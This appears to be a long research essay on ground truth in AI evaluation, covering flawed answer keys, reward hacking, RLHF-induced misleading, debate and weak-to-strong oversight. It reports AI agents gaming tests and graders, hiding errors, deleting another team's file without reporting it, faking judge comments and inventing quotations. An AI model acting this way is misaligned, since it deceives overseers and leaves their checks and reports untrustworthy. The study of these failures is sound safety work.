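Answer keys can become less reliable when questions get harder and checking doesn't keep up. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, collected questions and answers from specialists and put them through two stages of review. It also rejected questions that leading models already answered correctly, which keeps the exam hard but raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly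 and their answers never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones survive, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules did not require them to verify the answer in full. The organizers then did their own check and put the share at 18%. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

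In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside specialists and model-generated solutions, with in-house experts making the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The 73% of questions that were corrected or left unsettled did not all have wrong keys. Many of the problems were in the wording of the question, such as a missing assumption, and questions often stayed unsettled only because the reviewers lacked the right specialist.

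Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or key had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam, consistent with the earlier audits. Some caution is in order because models also helped find the errors and suggest repairs. A key that differed from several models' answers was more likely to be rechecked than a wrong key that matched them all.

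### What a 10% error rate does to a comparison

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and 100 of the keys are wrong. One system truly answers 85% of the questions correctly and another 95%. The effect on their scores depends on whether their mistakes match the key's:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Score if the key's mistakes are unrelated to the systems' | 76.5% | 85.5% |
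| Score if only the weaker system has learned the key's mistakes | 95% | 85.5% |
| Score if both have learned as many as they can | 95% | 95% |

If the mistakes are unrelated, each system earns credit only on the 900 questions with correct keys, where its accuracy is unchanged. This assumes that a system never matches a wrong key by luck. Both scores fall, and the better system's lead narrows from 10 points to 9. A perfect system would score 90%.

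The problem is worse in the last two rows. The weaker system makes 150 mistakes. If 100 of them are exactly the key's mistakes, it loses credit for only the other 50 and scores 95%. The stronger system makes 50 mistakes, so it can match at most 50 of the key's mistakes. It answers the other 50 of those questions correctly and loses credit for each one. Its highest possible score is also 95%, so the scores no longer show which system is better.

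Training against the key makes this more likely. A system that matches the key on every question, including its 100 mistakes, gets the highest possible score but is right only 90% of the time. Training that rewards matching the key will therefore favor it over the system that is right 95% of the time. A system could pick up these mistakes if the exam's questions leaked into its training data, if the same people wrote the practice questions, or if the key contains a misconception that is common on the web.

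Even unrelated errors in the answer key become a problem once systems get good. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that scores 89% may be answering nearly every question correctly, with most of its marked mistakes due to faults in the exam. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or key, so it can help identify questions to recheck.

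### Correct answers and preferred answers

The half of PPE that doesn't use Chatbot Arena votes tests whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer. Frick and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took questions from five benchmarks that a program can mark. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA), short programming tasks and following instructions.
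2. Four language models each answered the questions 32 times.
3. The benchmark's own checker marked every answer right or wrong.
4. They dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. This removes easy questions and many cases where the right answer was a lucky guess.
5. For each remaining question, they made five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and recorded how often the reward model or judge preferred the right one.

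Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to look alike, and the wrong ones contain mistakes that the model really made. A coin toss would score 50%:

| Judge | Knowledge | Maths | GPQA | Code | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5, with one set of judging instructions | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
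| Claude 3.5, with another set | 66% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| A simple baseline based on length | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% |

The two rows for Claude 3.5 illustrate how "correct" differs from "preferred". Changing the instructions moved its accuracy on maths by 23 points, but its agreement with the Chatbot Arena votes by only 2 points, from 67% to 65%. Someone who tested the judge only against votes would have concluded that the instructions hardly mattered.

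The two standards give different results in several situations. An answer key can't show which of two correct answers is clearer or kinder. Grading by the key also gives full marks to an answer that reaches the right number through nonsense, which a careful reader would reject. And a voter may prefer a wrong answer because it is well explained. So the assumption that experts always prefer correct answers is reasonable when the answer is a number or a working program, but less so for a question like how to break bad news to a relative, where several answers are correct and the manner matters most.

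An answer key also allows a cleaner overoptimization experiment than a gold reward model does. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to choose an answer from larger and larger sets, up to 32 answers. On the programming tasks, many reward models eventually chose worse answers as the sets grew. Frick and colleagues judged each program by whether it passed its tests, so the drop couldn't come from errors in a second neural network, though the result does depend on the tests being good.

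### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the test checks only that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list passes. A stricter test might compare the function's results with the right ones for five sample lists, but a function that just stores those five results also passes. More tests make such tricks harder, but no finite set covers every input. And if the system writing the function can edit the test file or the program that reports the score, it can pass without doing the task.

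Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because human reviewers and LLM judges can both miss it. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in a benchmark of command-line and coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent used one. The resulting reward-hacking rates cover only the planted loopholes, and an agent might also find others.

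Rates of cheating differ enormously between current models. The security company Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table adds four results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
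| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition goes beyond fooling a test. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A test that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

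Low cheating rates are possible, but they don't make a test safe to use as a training signal. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs today may cheat more often once training rewards the runs where cheating worked. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a dependable safeguard either. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, such as 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These aren't comparable with Gray Swan's figures, since the tasks and definitions differ.

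Whether agents cheat also depends on what they are told about the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents in total. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anybody else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. A faulty test that accepts one cheat can therefore lead other agents to cheat, because they treat the result as information about what is allowed.

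Agents may also investigate the grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. Researchers should therefore keep the scoring program where the system can't read or change it, and keep some tests hidden until training is over.

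### From settled questions to open-ended work

Answer keys are most useful for catching persuasive mistakes. A confident wrong answer to a maths problem gets the same mark as a hesitant one, and the refusals that gpt-oss-120b misjudged would have scored zero against an answer key. Researchers can therefore use a key to score people who are trying to oversee a system on questions those people can't answer themselves, as the next section describes.

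But somebody has to know the answer first, which rules out much of the work for which people would want to oversee a capable system. When Zhai and colleagues audited Humanity's Last Exam, they repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where independent reviewers can reproduce the answer. They were cautious about subjects with softer standards and moved those questions to the unsettled set. The corrected exam is more accurate than the original, but it is also less like open-ended work.

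A training method can do very well under these conditions for reasons that won't carry over. As with scripted rewards in robotics, a policy rewarded for a correct number gains nothing from flattery or from hiding a weak argument. If the same policy were asked for a recommendation on a merger or a treatment plan, it would be trained or graded on someone's impression of the answer, and both tactics could raise its score. A good result on keyed questions is evidence that the method can teach a system to find answers a checker would recognize, but it is little evidence about whether the system will be candid when there is no checker.

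Expert comparisons come closer to open-ended work, but they too start from a well-defined request. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Professionals often have to work out that context themselves before they can produce anything for an expert to compare.

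## Human overseers who cannot check the answer

Experts can grade a colleague's spreadsheet because they could have made one themselves. Oversight is harder when the system knows or can do more than the person judging it. The person then approves what looks right, and some wrong outputs reliably look right. Because these mistakes are systematic, a policy trained on the person's approval can learn to produce more of the wrong outputs that the person approves.

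OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to raters because they were watching video clips and could not judge depth. Clips in which the hand lined up with the object presumably won their comparisons, so the policy could learn to mislead raters without any plan to deceive them. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make distances easier to estimate. Someone had to notice the error first, but that was fairly easy because everyone knows what grasping an object involves.

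### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse the same problem in a software assistant. The assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log with or without this command. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have failed and hidden the error, or it may never have tried.

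Suppose the outcomes have these invented values. A hidden failure is worse than a reported one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed | Success | 5 | 5 |
| Failed, error reported | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Failed, error hidden | Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| Not attempted | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

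The rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 25% of the time and no attempt 75% of the time, so its expected value is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1. This is higher than the −2 for an honest error message, so under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the honest report 73% of the time.

If the installation works half the time, an assistant that reports its errors is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 on average, and it appears to the rater to be worth 1.5. An assistant that hides its errors is worth only 0.5 but appears to be worth 2, so training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

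The rater's only mistake is the estimate of 25%. If the rater thought that more than half of all empty logs were hidden failures, the rater would prefer honest reporting. Training makes the estimate less accurate, because once the assistant has learned to hide errors, every empty log is a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled, though they call that case unrealistic.

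In another of their examples, a rater's suspicion makes the assistant worse. A successful installation prints no message by default, so a rater who distrusts the lack of output teaches the assistant to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must appear whenever training replaces the best policy with a worse one (assuming that the same events always produce the same log). The reason is simple bookkeeping. A policy's apparent value is

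$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $J$ is its true value, $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate it and $E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. If the new policy looks better but is worse, then the overestimate must have grown, the underestimate must have shrunk, or both. They call the first result deceptive inflation. The second is overjustification, which means paying a real cost to make a good impression.

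One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases that standard training got wrong. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices lacked the necessary information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. No comparison can reveal how the rater would value those two outcomes. The remedy also requires a precise account of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person.

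Human overseers will probably work from partial views more often. In their survey of reasoning models, Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer and tasks take more steps.

### A test with real people and an answer key

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used two tasks with an answer key. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. Three to five people who read the passage without a time limit supplied the key. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the task's tests (34 on average).

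The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter policies for the reading task. One learned from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated a hurried reviewer, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

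Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The judges earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

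| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. According to the paper's summary, false positives, the wrong outputs that people accepted, rose "by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS". These figures are percentage points, as shown in the last row, and both rates rose by about 60% in relative terms.

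After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judging its reading answers were wrong more than half the time, worse than chance. They had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after training, so the increase did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters did not try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded policies for actual correctness, the policies improved at the task and misled people far less often.

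The trained reading policies invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Before training, a policy might defend one option at the start of an argument and the other at the end. The trained programming policy wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so reviewers gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

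### The dispute about the reading result

Part of this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reading policies received only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training. They used GPT-4o to compare the truncated stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the truncated ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

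They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model that can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance.

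Wen and colleagues respond in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because a person with limited time can't check a long text either, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues never mention either choice in their paper and present their set-up as standard.

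The defence works reasonably well for the reward model, since one that can't see the story does resemble an overseer who can't check. It works badly for the policy. With only the start of the story, the policy often knew less than its raters, who had the whole passage, and the worrying case is a system that knows more. The experiments so far cover these combinations:

| What the policy sees | What the reward model sees | Accuracy after training |
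| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the story | No story | About 50% |
| Whole story | Whole story | 72% |
| Whole story | No story | Not tested |

The last row is the closest to overseeing a capable system, and its outcome is hard to predict. A policy that has the correct answer might learn to give true arguments because they are the easiest to make convincing, or it might learn to give false ones that are even more convincing.

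The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the corrected policy's wrong answers are, but it gives fewer of them. In the original study, about half of the answers were wrong after training and people accepted about 70% of those, so roughly 35% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. If people accepted the corrected policy's wrong answers at the same rate, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted, close to the share before training.

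The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused reviewers, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They also accept that, in general, training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after preference training more than 80% of responses got the evaluators' top rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common on one of its benchmarks.

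### Staging the problem with a known answer

Researchers can study this kind of oversight only if somebody can eventually check the answer. The usual designs therefore give the overseer a handicap and keep the truth for scoring:

| Design | Overseer | Ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts who have a model's help | Experts' answers |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A small model that labels the training data | Labels that the experimenters hold back |
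| Debate | A judge who reads two opposing arguments | An answer key |

In sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts, hence the name. The non-experts try to reach the experts' level by using a model they cannot rely on. Bowman and colleagues worked out the method in 2022. In their experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable model answered multiple-choice questions better than either the model or people alone.

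On GPQA, specialists scored 65% and skilled outsiders 34%, so outsiders who scored 50% with assistance would have closed about half of the gap. The design needs tasks on which experts still clearly beat the model, and such tasks are getting harder to find.

Weak-to-strong generalization does without people. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes their main result: a model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial fraction of the difference between them. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

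$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student would have scored 80% with true labels, the PGR is 0.5.

A student model can outperform the weaker teacher it was trained to imitate. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation in which the student has already learned the relevant features from its earlier training, and the weak labels mostly determine which of them it uses. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, presumably because the student also learned the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in the early work still fell short of models trained on true labels, and tries to close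 the gap by learning which weak labels to trust.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The models predicted which of two chat answers was better, with labels from public preference datasets as the ground truth. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

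A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it held elsewhere. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team also tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's own training system with Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they tried only one simple way of prompting it for a preference.

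True labels also played a larger part than is apparent from the PGR. The student never trained on them, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from the true labels each time. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them do well without using the weak teacher. Anyone supervising a system on questions without known answers would have no such score.

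### Debate

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find an error alone can still recognize it when the opposing model points it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) review the mixed earlier evidence on debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people on QuALITY questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, one study found clear benefits when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not, while another study without that difference in information had more mixed results. Nearly all of these studies tested debaters that had not been trained to debate.

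Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained them. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward.) The task was competition mathematics, and each round went as follows:

1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in the role of "Alice", solved a problem and wrote out its solution.
2. The same policy, in the role of "Bob", read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, depending on the run.
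3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. This judge never changed during training.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without any critique. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy, and also to train a comparison policy that shows roughly how well any judge could do:

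| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The more important difference came later in training, when Alice's reward kept rising without a critic while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, they appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, and the baseline's 72.6% assumes stopping at exactly the right moment.

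In some debates, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to object anyway because the reward favoured objections. Some of his objections were genuine, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge by default, unless something restrains them. A word limit does that, but it also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

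They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the level of a debate with the normal judge. When the judge compared two solutions, the usual format in preference learning, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

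Two further runs used true labels to train Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. In one, Bob learned to say accurately whether each solution was correct. In the other, he earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. Progress was slow, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to a judge that is either hard to persuade or inconsistent. So a critic may be able to identify the right answer but unable to convince a weak judge of it, which limits what debate can achieve with such a judge.

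A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, did not find the same benefit. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems in the Wells study, most of which the starting model could already solve.

### From these experiments to people overseeing capable systems

All of these designs need the general carry-over argument from earlier, and three more specific premises:

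- A weak model makes the kinds of mistakes that a weak human overseer would make.
- Tasks with known answers resemble the tasks that lack them.
- The system does not exploit its overseer in ways that the experiment leaves out.

Small models and people are weak in different ways. A person is unlikely to mistake Alice's comments for their own opinion, but might give in to flattery or fatigue. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a far more capable system may cause different failures. In weak-to-strong training, a large model may also copy a human labeller's mistakes more readily than a small model's, because common human misconceptions appear many times in its training data, while a small model's quirks are new to it.

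The best reply is that weaker models may in fact oversee stronger ones. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues suggest they might, these experiments test that arrangement directly and don't need an analogy with people. This is fairly convincing for later generations. But people still have to oversee the first judge, and any flaw they miss in its judgment could pass to later models.

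A mathematics problem has one right answer, which gives the judge a firm basis for its decision. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions a judge will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. They could defend their choice of tasks by arguing that what matters is whether the overseer can check the answer, and that an experimenter can take that ability away by withholding time, information or skill. Their test was also unusually hard in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whereas someone reviewing a safety argument may need to find only one serious flaw. Finding a faulty step did not show whether the answer was right, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

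This reply covers questions that have a definite answer nobody present can verify, such as whether a program contains a security hole. It does not cover value judgments, where the experts who would supply the answer key may disagree. It also doesn't change the fact that the experimenters had a key. Kenton and colleagues could see without it that Bob was winning too often, but they needed it to confirm that the word limit kept accuracy up. A team working on questions it couldn't check would have to choose such settings without knowing how they affected accuracy.

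The premise about exploitation is the hardest to test. In weak-to-strong experiments, the small model usually labels a fixed set of examples in advance, so the student cannot influence its teacher. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, however, can influence its teacher, and Alice found a way to do so without anyone prompting her. A more capable system might also recognize which questions have known answers and behave well only on those, which no experiment with an answer key could detect.

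The best available reply comes from another debate experiment, in which the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. If that holds more widely, an overseer needs only a contest in which the truth is easier to defend, even if the system isn't well-meaning. But Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a habit or goal built in by earlier training, and they leave such habits and goals to future work.

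Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect faulty programs. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to do this almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write such programs. The new probe did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned to mislead reviewers through ordinary reward. One possible reason is that this policy had learned to write code that passes a quick inspection without internally distinguishing its faulty programs from its correct ones, which would leave a detector of dishonesty with no signal to read.

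## How to test a ground truth

Like the probe for faulty programs, a ground-truth source may work well in one case and fail in another. It is valid only for a particular use and range of outputs. Gehrmann gives an example from machine translation, in which CometKiwi, a small 2022 model that rates translations, and GPT-4o each had to pick the better of two closely matched translations. Judged against human ratings, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, compared with 77%.

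How a judge will be used matters as much as the range. A judge that scores every answer one point too high out of ten still ranks systems perfectly, but a developer who releases any system that averages 7 will release some that deserve a 6. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore advises researchers to choose a judge only after naming the decision it will inform.

### Reliability and validity

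A source is reliable if it gives the same answer twice, and valid if it gives the right answer for the purpose. Reliability is easier to measure, because a researcher only has to repeat the question or ask somebody else. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents LLM judges that fail even this check by contradicting their own earlier ratings.

An unreliable source can still give an accurate average, since random errors largely cancel over 10,000 items and repeated ones don't.

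Agreement between two judges is also a form of reliability. In Gehrmann's test of summaries, two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time but matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. If two judges were each right 72% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 60% of items. So either these two models share most of their mistakes or they both judged the summaries better than the human labellers did, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

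For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computing course label 720 items from Anthropic-HH in two formats: scoring each reply from 1 to 5, and choosing between two replies or declaring no preference. Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices. But the same annotator's preference matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, and most of the items that annotators disagreed on in one format were not the ones they disagreed on in the other.

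Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, which neither kappa score could have shown. Some of the gap is probably ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because nobody labelled the same items twice in the same format.

### Scoring the same systems with a second source

One way to test validity is to score the same systems with a second source, built from different data, and report whether the ranking changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with an answer key. Two LLM judges also marked the answers right or wrong:

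| Source | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Answer key | +4.8 points |
| Mistral Large as judge | −12.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B as judge | −11.5 points |

Both judges ranked the weaker model first by a wide margin because they marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this accuracy with Youden's J, the share of right answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect marking gives 1. The judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's.

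If Fiedler had checked one of these judges against the other, the ranking would have stayed the same and seemed to confirm the mistake, even though the judges come from different companies. An answer key or a panel of experts, where one exists, is therefore a much better second source than another language model.

When a ranking changes with the source of ground truth, the change doesn't show which source is wrong. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the reward model InternLM2-20B scored 63% against the answer keys, and the smaller InternLM2-7B scored 60%. But Chatbot Arena users preferred the policy trained on the smaller model's labels to the one trained on the larger model's, by 31 points on the site's scale, or roughly 54 wins in 100. Both results may be right, because recognizing correct answers is a different task from producing a chatbot that people like. A researcher who finds such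 a reversal should report both rankings and say which task the paper is about.

### Auditing the outputs after training

Researchers can also draw a random sample of outputs and have people judge them without seeing the source's verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did this for an LLM judge that scored the reasoning behind forecasts of real events. Human raters scored the reasoning for 170 randomly sampled events without seeing the forecasting model's name or the judge's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, people and the judge differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's.

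The blind, random design is good, but the figures are less impressive than they look. Suppose people and the judge each give a 4 to 70% of items and split the rest evenly between 3 and 5, with no relation between the two sets of scores. Their scores would still differ by only 0.51 points on average, and 95.5% would be within one point of each other. The average size of the disagreement also doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too harsh. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* instead recommends measuring signed bias, which does show this, and comparing how widely the two sets of scores spread.

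The forecasts also came from models that nobody had trained against this judge, so the audit covers only ordinary outputs. For preference learning, the sample has to come from the policy after training. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, users voted blind on outputs from nine trained policies, and four of the nine did no better than the model they had started from. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, which is fairly weak optimization, and stronger optimization might have given worse results.

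A random sample can miss rare failures. If one output in 200 has a serious flaw, an audit of 200 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires auditing about 600. Researchers can search for rare failures deliberately, but they can't use what they find to estimate how common the failures are. Human auditors will also miss flaws they can't recognize, as the students who approved faulty programs did.

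### Planting a known flaw

When nobody can tell whether a natural output has a flaw, researchers can plant one and count how often the source finds it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted a flaw in a whole model. They gave it invented documents describing quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models.

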